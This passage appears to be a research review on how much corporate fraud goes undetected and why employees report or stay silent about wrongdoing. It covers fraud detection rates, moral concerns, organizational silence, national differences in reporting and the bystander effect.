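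In Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, the calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that fraud had been as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. The share of frauds that come to light in normal times is then:

detection rate = share of other companies found out ÷ share of former Andersen clients found out

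Suppose investigators find fraud at 9 of every 100 former Andersen clients and 3 of every 100 other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, 6 of every 9 frauds at the other companies must have gone undetected, so the detection rate is one-third.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. The answer depended on the measure of fraud:

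- Frauds that an auditor brought out, directly or indirectly, gave a detection rate of 0.29, from only 21 cases.
- Corrections of published accounts that went beyond clerical errors gave 0.34, from 168 cases.
- Shareholder suits for securities fraud gave 0.47, from 63 cases.
- SEC accounting enforcement actions gave 0.52, from 59 cases.

Dyck and colleagues prefer the first two, because new auditors were best placed to find that kind of misconduct. Combining them gives a detection rate of 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that share by 0.33 gives their main estimate, that 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, with an interval from 7 to 14 percent. Using the detection rate for shareholder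 suits, 0.47, would give about 7 percent. They regard 0.47 as too high, since a stricter audit would not reveal every failure to disclose. The 2014 draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales put the detection rate at one-quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven, so older accounts of this work give higher estimates of fraud.

If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true number of hidden frauds is higher than the estimate. The estimate could instead be too high if the first assumption is wrong and Andersen attracted or tolerated more dishonest clients, because their extra fraud would be treated as evidence of hidden fraud elsewhere. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They repeated the comparison for frauds detected in 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention should have faded, and found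 no statistically significant difference. These tests do not fully rule out that nervous new auditors demanded corrections that more relaxed ones would reasonably have let pass, which would also make hidden fraud look more common than it is.

The estimate greatly reduces the share of frauds that employees were the first to expose. If a third of frauds come to light, the 216 exposed frauds in the earlier study imply about 650 in total. Employees were the first to expose 26 of them, or 4 percent. With a detection rate of 0.47, the figure is about 6 percent. Both percentages are rough because they rely on a detection rate measured on a different set of frauds. They also count only public exposure, so they leave out employees who may have told a manager about a fraud that stayed hidden.

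### What a report adds once someone has made it

Even when employees are not the first to uncover a fraud, they may supply the evidence that turns a suspicion into a case. The detection shares do not include this role. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) matched US government records of employees' allegations to enforcement actions over false accounts. When a whistleblower was involved, the companies and the employees responsible paid larger penalties, and executives received longer prison sentences. Inside evidence may have strengthened the government's cases, but employees may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavier punishment anyway. A study of past cases cannot completely separate these explanations.

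*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines employees' internal reports, using records from a large provider of reporting systems. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Early reports may let a company fix problems before they grow, or companies that encourage reporting may simply be better run. Either explanation could also account for ACFE's figures, which show a median loss of $100,000 at organizations with a formal reporting mechanism and $150,000 at those without one.

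## How clear, serious and provable the problem looks to a witness

Before reporting a problem to a hotline or a newspaper, an employee has usually judged whether it is wrong, how serious it is, and whether they can prove it. Some problems meet only some of these tests. An accountant who finds a forged invoice for $200 knows that it is wrong and has proof, but the forgery has done little harm. An engineer who calculates that a part may fail is worried about people's lives, but has only an estimate as evidence, and perhaps nobody has broken a rule.

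Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organizations. Witnesses were more likely to report wrongdoing when they had convincing evidence and when it was serious. The same employees described both the wrongdoing and their response to it, so part of the link may come from people who reported wrongdoing and later remembered it as more serious or better documented than it had seemed at the time.

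A witness can also be sure that something is wrong without feeling obliged to report it. In *Who Blows the Whistle and Why?* (1991), Miceli, Near and Schwenk questioned 653 directors of internal auditing who had seen what they took to be wrongdoing. The directors were less likely to report it when they did not feel that morality or their job required them to. Those who rated their own job performance as below average also reported less, perhaps because they trusted their own judgment less or felt less secure. Directors were more likely to go to an outside agency when they thought that the public or their co-workers had been harmed.

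Employees who complain are often right. *Whistle‐blowing to internal auditors* surveyed 129 chief internal auditors at US manufacturing companies. Of these auditors, 71 percent had received complaints in the previous two years, and investigators found 65 percent of the complaints to be true. Some of the rest may have been true but impossible to prove. The 65 percent figure doesn't cover suspicions that employees kept to themselves, which were probably weaker on average.

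### How much doubt lowers reporting

The clearest effect sizes come from *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019), which reanalyzed MSPB's 2010 survey of federal employees. It compared 1,764 witnesses who had told a supervisor, an Inspector General or another party that might act with 1,312 who had not reported at all. It left out 601 who had told only friends, co-workers or someone the questionnaire did not list. If they are included, 48 percent of witnesses told someone who might act, which fits the earlier estimate of around half.

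MSPB asked employees to imagine seeing a danger, fraud or waste tomorrow, and to say how much various worries would affect their decision to report it. Their ratings of three worries were so closely correlated that Dungan and colleagues averaged them into one score for doubt: that the matter might not be serious enough, that it might not count as wrongdoing, and that the proof might be insufficient. Employees who have one of these worries therefore tend to have the others, and we can't tell from this survey which one matters most.

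Dungan and colleagues estimated how each score relates to the odds of reporting, holding the other scores constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In their sample, the odds of reporting were 1,764 to 1,312, or 1.34, a 57 percent chance. One more point of doubt on a four-point scale multiplied the odds by 0.83, lowering them to 1.12, a chance of about 53 percent. The table gives the same calculation for two moral concerns.

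| One point more of | Odds multiplied by (95% confidence interval) | Chance of reporting, starting from 57% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about seriousness or proof | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.92) | 53% |
| Concern about disloyalty | 0.88 (0.76 to 1.00) | 54% |
| Concern for people outside the organization | 1.32 (1.20 to 1.45) | 64% |

These effects are modest, and the effect of doubt is probably underestimated. The questions measured how hesitant a person is in general rather than how strong the evidence was in the case they saw, which is what matters to a witness. Even a cautious employee has little to doubt if they have a signed confession. Employees also answered after the event, so having reported something may have made some of them less hesitant.

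MSPB also asked how likely employees would be to blow the whistle if the wrongdoer were, for example, their supervisor or a contractor. Among witnesses, doubt had no detectable relationship with these answers, probably because the question assumes a wrongdoer, while a real witness has to work out whether there is one. This is a serious weakness of hypothetical questions. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, objects that researchers have repeated for decades, without empirical evidence, that imagined choices fail to predict real ones. The federal survey provides some evidence for that claim here.

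### Seriousness and proof come together

In a supplement to the paper, Dungan and colleagues reported that each step up in how often the wrongdoing occurred, from "once or rarely" to "occasionally" to "frequently", multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.30. The amount of money involved made no detectable difference, although the loss exceeded $100,000 in about a third of cases.

Frequent wrongdoing may provoke more reports because it does more harm, but it also gives witnesses more chances to collect proof and makes it harder to believe in an honest mistake. These explanations are hard to separate, and most field evidence on severity has the same problem. Serious cases tend to leave more documents behind, and people remember them better, so survey respondents are more likely to mention them. A researcher who finds that witnesses report serious cases more often cannot easily tell whether the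 witnesses were responding to the harm or to the evidence.

An experiment can separate the effects of seriousness and proof by giving each participant one of four stories, with the harm large or small and the proof strong or weak. But it would measure what participants say they would do, so it would probably exaggerate both effects, judging by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's meta-analysis.

Federal employees face an extra difficulty because the law sets its own threshold of seriousness. It protects those who disclose any violation of law, but mismanagement and waste must be "gross", and a danger to public health or safety must be "substantial and specific". MSPB thought it impractical to teach survey respondents what these terms mean in law, and a witness with a vague worry is unlikely to find them easier. MSPB urged agencies to convince staff that managers want to hear any reasonable suspicion,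 even without absolute proof. According to The Psychologist, Miceli, Near and two colleagues suggested in 2012 that organizations teach employees what counts as sufficient evidence to speak out.

### Fairness against loyalty

Two witnesses with the same evidence can still disagree about whether reporting is right. Reporting a colleague sets loyalty (favoring one's own group) against fairness (treating everyone alike). Waytz, Dungan and Young tested this in five studies of online workers (*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, 2013).

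Researchers first measured how much 83 people valued fairness over loyalty, and asked how likely each would be to report seven offenses if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. People who put more weight on fairness were more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in willingness between people.

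A correlation can't show that valuing fairness over loyalty makes people more willing to report, so Waytz and colleagues next tried to change which one people valued more. They asked 142 people to write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale of willingness to report, the fairness writers averaged 4.98 and the loyalty writers 4.47, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. A repeat with 151 people found a smaller gap of 0.36 standard deviations. In both studies, the essay affected willingness mostly when the offender was a friend or relative, and hardly at all when the offender was a stranger.

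The seriousness of the offense mattered much more than the essay. In the first essay experiment, participants who wrote about loyalty gave average ratings of 3.82 for stealing $1 from a tip jar, 5.02 for embezzling $1,000 and 6.33 for a fatal stabbing. They gave only 2.91 for using and selling marijuana, a crime in most of the United States at the time, so illegality is a poor guide to whether people think an act deserves a report. The essay made no detectable difference to their answers about the stabbing.

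In a test of behavior, 157 online workers wrote essays on fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, then saw careless work that an earlier participant had supposedly done. Those who wrote about fairness scored higher (4.36 against 3.72 on a seven-point scale) on a measure that combined two questions, whether to block that person from future studies and whether the person had broken any rules. The second question is about judging wrongdoing rather than deciding to report it. The loyalty essay may have made people see the same work as less wrong, in which case loyalty affects their judgment before they weigh it against fairness.

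The 2019 federal analysis tested whether these concerns matter outside such experiments. Concern for people outside the organization had the largest effect of the 14 factors in the model, but neither moral concern predicted whether people reported internally or externally. In another study, of 150 online workers, the two concerns were the only factors that predicted willingness to report. Yet when the same people ranked the 14 factors by importance, concern for others came ninth and loyalty eleventh, so people may overlook moral motives when they explain whistleblowing.

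The loyalty result is weaker than it looks. The federal questions about loyalty covered worry about getting someone in trouble and about being seen as disloyal, which is partly a fear for oneself. Loyalty and fear-of-reprisal scores correlated at 0.67, so the analysis could separate them only roughly. When Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened, the loyalty effect was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of concern for others remained as strong as before.

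Loyalty can also lead a witness to report. A witness who feels loyal to the company as a whole, or to the profession, may report to protect it from a few people. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that witnesses choose between different loyalties as well as between loyalty and fairness, and that the choice depends on how abstractly they think about the situation.

### How a suspicion changes over time

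Surveys usually treat reporting as a single decision, but a witness to something ambiguous may take months to work out what they saw. Psychologists call this process sensemaking. People form a plausible account of an unclear event, then may or may not revise it as they learn more. Blenkinsopp and Edwards (2008) used this idea in *On not blowing the whistle* to explain silence in a clinical setting, and coined the term "cues for inaction" to help explain how it begins and persists.

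Suppose a clerk notices that a supplier has billed twice for one delivery. She asks a colleague, who says that the second bill covers a replacement. The explanation is plausible, and the colleague seems unworried, which she may take as further evidence that nothing is wrong. Three months later the supplier bills twice again. She already has an explanation, and to see the second incident as fraud she must also accept that she was wrong about the first. Reporting is also more awkward now, because somebody will ask why she waited. Each step is reasonable given what she knew, but she may now be less likely to report, even though two double bills are better evidence of fraud than one.

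Events can also push a witness toward reporting. *How Perceptions and Emotions Shaped Employee Silence* (Edwards, Lawrence and Ashkanasy, 2016) examines an Australian hospital where staff worried about a surgeon whom the press called "Dr. Death". Their responses ranged from confiding in trusted people to going outside the hospital, and the paper concludes that the decision to speak is a continuing process influenced by emotions and critical events. The study used only public transcripts, in which people explained their silence after the scandal had broken, when it was harder to remember an innocent reading of the early signs. Watkins's account has the same weakness, but it fits the pattern because she had doubted the Raptor deals for weeks when Skilling's resignation prompted her letter.

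### A forged invoice and a part that may fail

Most of this evidence concerns cases like the forged invoice, where someone has already broken a known rule and a document proves it. But in the engineer's case, the harm has not happened yet and colleagues can dispute the calculation. The engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were in this position.

Waiting also helps the engineer less than it helps the clerk. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the part fails once in 50 uses, which would be unacceptable, or once in 1,000, which would be fine. The part then works ten times in a row. A bad part would do that 82 percent of the time and a good one 99 percent of the time, so her estimate that the part is bad should fall only from 50 to 45 percent. But her colleagues may see ten successes as proof that she was wrong.

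Several findings should therefore weaken in her case:

- **Frequency.** A second forged invoice makes fraud more obvious. Taking the same risk again without an accident makes it look normal, so repetition could reduce reporting instead of increasing it.
- **Seriousness.** Waytz's participants imagined offenses that had certainly happened. The engineer has to weigh a terrible outcome against a small chance of it, and people may discount it more heavily than the numbers justify.
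- **Fairness.** If colleagues made an honest judgment that she disputes, nobody has cheated and there is no offender to treat impartially. Loyalty to a team working toward a deadline could still hold her back.

Concern for others should carry over better, since the people at risk are outside the company. Doubt should have a stronger effect than in the federal survey, because the engineer's evidence is inherently uncertain. These are all inferences, since neither Dungan's nor Waytz's team compared completed offenses with uncertain risks.

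After a report, an investigator can check the invoice against the supplier's records and establish whether someone forged it, but nobody can confirm a one-in-50 risk that way. Even an accident would not prove the estimate was right. The engineer therefore needs a manager who will act on a probability, and if she expects the manager to ask for proof, she may decide she has nothing to report.

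## Fear, futility and national culture as causes of silence

An engineer who expects her manager to demand proof may never have raised a concern with him. Colleagues may have told her that he reacts to bad news this way, or she may assume that all managers do. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) tries to explain how such expectations spread until most of an organization's employees withhold what they know.

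### How an organization falls silent

*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter account of the same model, traces silence back to top managers through a four-step process.

1. **Managers' fears and beliefs.** Most people dislike negative feedback, and managers tend to find it less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Some managers also hold beliefs that they rarely state: that employees are selfish and untrustworthy, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health while dissent does damage.

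2. **Structures and habits.** Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves, seldom survey their staff and create few channels for upward communication. When an employee objects to a plan, they put the objection down to self-interest or misunderstanding. If they do ask for opinions, they ask people who are likely to agree with them.

3. **A shared expectation.** Employees compare notes and conclude together that speaking up is risky or useless. Much of their evidence is second-hand. If someone criticizes a policy and then misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events whether or not there was a connection.

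4. **Apparent confirmation.** Managers who hear no objections may take the silence for agreement. Meanwhile, employees who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, which managers read as proof that they were right about them.

The third step implies that employees can overestimate the danger of speaking up. A company that has never punished anyone for reporting could still have a silent staff, and its managers might not know. Morrison and Milliken also expect the shared belief to be strongest where employees resemble one another, stay for a long time and depend on each other's work, because such employees talk to each other most. People in a close-knit department could therefore be less likely to speak up than people in a loose one.

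Other conditions encourage silence through their effect on managers. Top teams that have been together for years question their assumptions less, and a hierarchy with many levels separates them from the employees who see problems. Morrison and Milliken suggest that hiring top managers from outside can widen the gap between managers and employees, but they also recommend new top managers as a way to end established silence. Both could be true, since newcomers know fewer people but also have fewer old assumptions to defend.

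The model draws on earlier research about feedback, group decisions and how people interpret their surroundings. That research supports the separate steps better than the whole sequence. Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers, in which 29 percent of the lowest-ranking supervisors believed that staff where they worked were encouraged to speak their minds. The expectation in the third step therefore seems common, but the survey isn't evidence that managers' beliefs produced it. To test that, researchers would have to measure top managers' beliefs in many organizations and then track the structures and the silence over several years.

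### The reasons employees give

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university about times when they had kept a concern to themselves. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23 percent said they definitely were not.

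Many interviewees gave more than one reason for their silence. The table shows what they feared or expected, with the number of people calculated from the study's percentages.

| Expected result of speaking up | People (of 40) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 12 | 30% |
| Damaged relationships | 11 | 27.5% |
| No effect (futility) | 10 | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 | 22.5% |
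| Harm to somebody else | 8 | 20% |

The counts for futility and retaliation differ by only one person, so their ranking could easily change with another 40 interviewees. The ranking also depends on what counts as fear. Fear of formal punishment was about as common as futility. Fear was more common than futility if it covers all the harms to the person who speaks, including labels, damaged relationships and retaliation. Between 12 and 32 people mentioned at least one of these, depending on how many gave more than one.

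Milliken and colleagues argue that employees fear being labeled troublemakers because of what follows. Colleagues may hear an ordinary question from a labeled employee as an attack. They leave the employee out of discussions, information and cooperation become harder to get, the employee's work gets worse, and their career suffers. The researchers present this as speculation based on their interviews. It would explain why people stay afraid in companies that never dismiss anyone for complaining, since most of the harm comes from colleagues.

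The interviews give some support to the idea that employees learn silence from one another. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that others knew about the issue and felt as uneasy about raising it. One woman at a financial firm stayed silent because the boss had told a colleague with the same complaint not to expect any more. But these are the interviewees' impressions of their colleagues, and people who have kept quiet may like to believe that everyone else did too.

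Most of the topics were also not wrongdoing in the way that fraud is. The most common, mentioned by 37.5 percent, was the poor performance or incompetence of a colleague or boss. Ethical or fairness issues came up in 20 percent of interviews and harassment or abuse in 17.5 percent. Someone who won't report a colleague's poor performance might still report a theft, because theft is more serious and easier to prove. But reporting theft may also carry a greater risk of retaliation, so it is unclear whether the interviews overstate or understate silence about serious wrongdoing.

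### Rules that nobody tests

Some employees stay silent even when their manager has done nothing to discourage them from speaking up. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) attributes this to beliefs, which people take for granted, about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In their first study, based on interviews at a large corporation, Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped explain why employees were reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. They then used surveys to test how common the beliefs were and whether they helped predict silence.

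They identified five beliefs: that the boss will take criticism of a practice as personal criticism, that one needs solid data or a solution before speaking up, that one must not go over the boss's head, that one must not embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up harms one's career. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, a trade-press account of the study, quotes it as saying that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." An employee who thinks this way may not feel afraid, and may consider it bad manners to go over the boss's head even when the boss is responsible for the problem.

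These beliefs survive because people who follow them never see evidence against them. Suppose a new analyst believes she must bring a complete solution before mentioning a problem. She finds an error in a pricing model, has no solution, and says nothing. Her manager would have thanked her for reporting it, but she never finds out, so she has the same reason to keep quiet next time. A manager's good behavior can therefore take a long time to have an effect, unless the manager asks people directly about problems they have not solved.

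Morrison and Milliken's model and Detert and Edmondson's differ on where employees' expectations about speaking up come from. In the first, employees learn them from how their own managers behave. In the second, employees may bring them from earlier jobs, school or family. Both probably happen in most companies, but they call for different remedies, because replacing a hostile manager does little for employees who would stay silent under any manager.

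### Fear against futility

Researchers have also classified silence by its motive. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) separates resigned silence, when people have given up on changing anything, from fearful silence, which protects the person staying silent, and protective silence, which protects a colleague or the organization. *Do I hear the whistle?* (Knoll and van Dick, 2013) adds self-serving silence, when someone withholds information for their own advantage. Loyalty becomes a barrier to reporting when it motivates protective silence. One of Milliken's interviewees said nothing about a problem because he did not want to make his predecessor, who was about to retire, look bad.

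Protective silence is sometimes justified, as when an employee keeps a colleague's illness confidential. A survey that counts every withheld fact as a failure will overstate the problem.

Whether fear or futility matters more is partly a matter of how people combine them. Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to a calculation of expected benefits and costs, which a simple formula can express. A person speaks up if

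p × B > r × C

where p is the chance that speaking will solve the problem, B is how much the person values solving it, r is the chance of suffering for it, and C is how bad that would be.

Suppose an employee values solving a problem at 100 and keeping her job at 200. She thinks a report would have a 30 percent chance of solving the problem and a 20 percent chance of making her lose her job. The expected gain is 30 and the expected loss is 40, so she stays silent. If the risk of losing her job fell to 10 percent, the expected loss would be 20 and she would speak. She would also speak if the chance of success rose to 50 percent, because the expected gain would be 50. She could therefore truthfully give either "fear" or "futility" as her reason for staying silent, and a survey that allows only one answer would record whichever came to mind.

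The formula also shows that protection has limits. If an employee is certain that reporting will change nothing, p is zero, and the expected benefit never exceeds the cost, even when there is no risk. People can come to expect this after repeatedly failing to change anything, so a manager who politely ignores every report may stop a department from reporting even if no one is afraid.

Milliken and colleagues warn that the calculation leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily remember events that fit their fear, so they are likely to overestimate r. Fear can therefore have a larger effect than the true risk justifies, and showing people accurate numbers about retaliation may not remove the fear.

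MSPB's 2010 survey points more to futility than to fear. MSPB concluded that federal employees cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves. But the survey question was hypothetical, and concern for results is a more flattering answer than fear.

### Speaking and silence have different causes

The best evidence on which factor predicts behavior comes from Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021). *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* compared perceived impact, the belief that one can make a difference at work, with psychological safety, the shared belief in a team that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated. The first is roughly the opposite of futility, and the second is roughly the opposite of fear. Perceived impact was more strongly related to how much people spoke up, and psychological safety was more strongly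 related to how much they withheld.

According to Psych Safety's summary, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a meta-analysis of 162 papers, calculated how much each belief contributed to the variation that the researchers could predict.

| | Share due to perceived impact | Share due to psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable variation in voice | 67% | 28% |
| Predictable variation in silence | 11% | 85% |

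These are shares of the variation that the researchers could predict, so the last figure means that safety accounts for 85 percent of the predicted variation in silence, not 85 percent of all silence. Much of the variation may have unmeasured causes. The evidence on silence is also thinner, with about 12,500 respondents compared with more than 50,000 for voice.

Speaking and silence can have different causes because, although an employee who raises a concern has not withheld it, the number of concerns raised and the number withheld can vary separately. Suppose that three employees work in the same team for a year. The first has four concerns and raises all of them. The second has ten, raises four and withholds six. The third has none. The first two speak equally often, but only the second is silent in the sense used here, which is withholding concerns. The third does not speak but has nothing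 to withhold. A manager who counts how often people speak would rate the first two as equally open.

Sherf and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence, so how much people speak up accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in how much they withhold (0.15² ≈ 0.02). They found the same pattern when they repeated the study with a panel of employees over six months. According to the summary, people's earlier voice and silence did not predict their later sense of impact or safety, which suggests that these beliefs come before the behavior. Six months may be too short to detect the slow learning that Morrison and Milliken describe.

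Burnout is also more closely linked to silence than to voice. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a review of 84 studies with 34,975 people, found an overall correlation of 0.36 between burnout and either greater silence or lower voice. Morrison and Milliken had predicted something similar, arguing that it is stressful to act as if a known problem did not exist. But exhausted people may also lack the energy to raise problems, and a correlation cannot show whether burnout or silence comes first.

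Fear therefore predicts silence better than futility does. This is less clear for a witness to one serious problem, who either reports it or does not, because either fear or futility could decide the choice. Most of the research also concerns everyday ideas and worries. Fear probably matters more than it did in these studies when retaliation would be severe, and futility probably matters more when everyone knows that the people in charge are the wrongdoers.

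A lack of power can produce both fear and a sense of futility. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries, and found that feeling powerless plays a key part in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. A junior employee may reasonably expect that nobody will listen and that anyone can punish her. In Milliken's interviews, the employee's inexperience, short tenure or low rank came up in 32.5 percent of cases, more often than any of the fears in the table.

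### Culture as an explanation

Managers and employees in different countries may have different ideas about whether a subordinate should ever criticize a superior. Researchers often describe these differences in terms of power distance, the degree to which people accept that authority is unequal and should go unchallenged, and collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual. Morrison and Milliken expected top managers from high power distance cultures to feel especially threatened by criticism from below. Many people also expect collectivism to produce silence, because criticism disturbs the group.

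The evidence supports the first expectation better than the second. In *Impact of Individual Cultural Values on Employee Silence*, Karakuş and Akçakanat studied employees in the United States and Türkiye and found that power distance increased resigned and fearful silence, while collectivism reduced both but increased protective silence. Collectivist employees may therefore be less afraid to speak up than individualists but more inclined to protect colleagues, so either group could stay silent about an accountant's false invoice.

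Karakuş and Akçakanat measured the values of individuals, not national averages. Even if Turkish employees who respect authority are quieter than those who do not, countries with more respect for authority may not have quieter employees overall, because countries differ in many other ways. Knoll and colleagues (2021) studied the four motives for silence across 33 countries in *International differences in employee silence motives*. They found links with power distance and one form of collectivism, but the differences between countries did not consistently fit cultural stereotypes.

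When a study compares only two countries, no statistical method can also separate the effect of culture from the effects of other national differences. *Culture and Whistleblowing* (Tavakoli, Keenan and Crnjak-Karanović, 2003) compared managers in Croatia and the United States using the cultural dimensions of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Croatia had also recently been through a war and the end of one-party rule, and its unemployment was much higher. Any difference in the managers' attitudes could come from culture or from any of these other conditions.

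### What the national figures show

ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) found the widest range of reporting rates. In India, 82 percent of witnesses said they had reported the misconduct they observed, the highest rate of any country, compared with 37 percent in Russia, the lowest. ECI surveyed 18,000 employees, about 1,000 per country, in 13 countries in 2015 and five more in 2017. If three in ten had seen misconduct, each national rate would rest on about 300 witnesses and have a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, so chance could not account for the 45-point gap between India and Russia.

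Power distance does not explain the differences in reporting rates between countries either. India and Russia both score high on Hofstede's power distance index, far above the United States. In the United States, 69 percent of witnesses said they had reported. If respect for authority were the main influence, India's rate should be closer to Russia's than to the American rate.

Fear of retaliation does not easily explain the ranking either. India had the highest rates of both reporting and retaliation, and 74 percent of employees there who reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation. China had the lowest rate of retaliation, at 29 percent. ECI has found that reporting and retaliation usually rise and fall together. One reason may be that managers have more people to punish where more people report, although this would raise the number of cases rather than the share of reporters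 who suffer retaliation.

Another possibility is that people in some countries are more likely to answer "yes" to any question. This would raise the measured rates of both reporting and retaliation there even if behavior were the same. Researchers can check for this by including opposite statements, such as "I reported it" and "I told nobody", and counting how many people agree with both. The ECI release describes no such check, so part of India's lead could come from how people answer surveys.

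Respondents in different countries may also mean different things by misconduct. In the same release, 48 percent of employees in Indonesia said they had observed misconduct, compared with 15 percent in Japan. Japanese workplaces may be more honest, or Japanese employees may apply the word only to serious offenses. If they do, the misconduct they observed would be more serious on average, and the two countries' reporting rates would not be directly comparable.

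ECI's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) gives a much higher figure for Japan, 40 percent in 2022, after ECI switched to its list of specific kinds of misconduct. Japan still had the lowest rate, and Kenya had the highest, at 85 percent. Between 2020 and 2022, the share fell from 66 to 57 percent in China and rose from 55 to 63 percent in France. National cultures do not change that much in two years, so a gap of eight or nine points between two countries in a single year is weak evidence of a cultural difference, though most countries' figures moved by five points or less.

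### Law, jobs and channels

Legal protection could explain these rankings instead of culture, because employees may speak more where a court would help them, but the law on paper is a poor guide to the rankings. India's parliament passed a whistleblower protection act in 2014, but the government had not brought it into force when ECI did its surveys. Japan has had one since 2006, yet a survey of 16 countries by the Institute of Business Ethics (IBE) found Japanese employees the least likely to raise concerns about misconduct. Two countries are too few to show that laws have no effect. Employees may also not know what the law says, or may doubt that a court would act before their savings ran out.

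Job security is harder to judge because it depends on both how hard a worker is to dismiss and how quickly they could find another job. In the formula above, protection from dismissal lowers r, and good job prospects lower C. An American manager could usually lose a job with little notice but had good prospects of finding another, while a Croatian manager in 2003 had more legal protection but fewer vacancies to apply for. A single measure of job security would hide this difference, and neither the ECI release nor the cultural comparisons separate the two factors.

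The IBE survey suggests another explanation, which is how companies treat employees with concerns. Japanese employees were the least likely to know that their organization had written ethical standards or a confidential way of reporting. They were also less satisfied than average with what happened after they spoke up, and among the most likely to feel pressured to compromise standards, often by a boss's orders or an unrealistic deadline. An employee who doesn't know of a confidential channel and expects a poor outcome has good reason to keep quiet, even without any special respect for harmony or hierarchy.

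Culture may still have shaped the channels. A company whose managers dislike criticism from below has little reason to advertise a hotline, as Morrison and Milliken's second step predicts. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare Japanese employees who know about a confidential channel with those who do not, controlling for employer size and industry. If the informed employees report about as often as people elsewhere, culture matters mainly through the channels companies provide. If they still report less, something about the employees themselves or their wider circumstances must contribute.

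### Differences within a country

Even the largest national gap is a weak guide to whether any one witness will report. In a group of 100 Indian and 100 Russian witnesses who match ECI's figures, 82 Indians and 37 Russians report. Nationality accounts for about 21 percent of the variation in reporting within this group, and the other 79 percent is between witnesses from the same country. The national share is largest for this pair because India and Russia have the most extreme reporting rates. For countries with closer rates, such as India and the United States, it falls to about 2 percent.

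How researchers count reports can affect the reporting rate almost as much as the country does. In MSPB's 2010 survey, the rate is 32 points lower when only reports to the immediate supervisor count, rather than reports to anyone. The gap between the United States and Russia in ECI's data is also 32 points. Milliken's interviewees all studied at one university, but some had never felt unable to speak, while others felt unable to raise anything.

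Offices of one multinational company in different countries allow a cleaner comparison, because they can share the same policies and hotline. If reporting still differed between offices with the same rules, those rules could not be the reason, but local law, the job market and culture could. Comparing teams within one office would remove most of those factors too, so any remaining differences would come from the teams' managers, their members and the problems they had seen.

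## What changes when many people know

Most of the people in Milliken's interviews who had kept a concern to themselves thought that colleagues also knew about the problem. When several people know about a problem, any of them could report it, but their shared knowledge can also make each of them less likely to speak, in three ways.

An employee may feel less responsible because others could act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. She may see that her colleagues are calm and conclude that nothing is wrong, while they conclude the same from her, a pattern known as pluralistic ignorance. Or she may assume that managers already know what everyone around her knows.

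These three reasons for silence call for different remedies. An employee who is waiting for a colleague to report has recognized the problem and might act if she learned that nobody else would. Telling an employee to take responsibility won't help if her colleagues' calm has persuaded her that there is no problem. An employee who thinks the managers already know needs to find out that they don't.

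### Waiting for someone else

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese outside her New York home, and the New York Times reported that 38 neighbors had watched without calling the police. Later work found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018, *Yes, I'll do it*), but the story led Darley and Latané to test whether people help less when they know others are present (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968).

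Each student in their experiment sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with one, two or five other supposed students, whose voices were recordings. One of these supposed students mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have a severe one. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the real student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell an assistant.

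| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Time taken (seconds) | Calculated chance that at least one bystander reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 | 84% |

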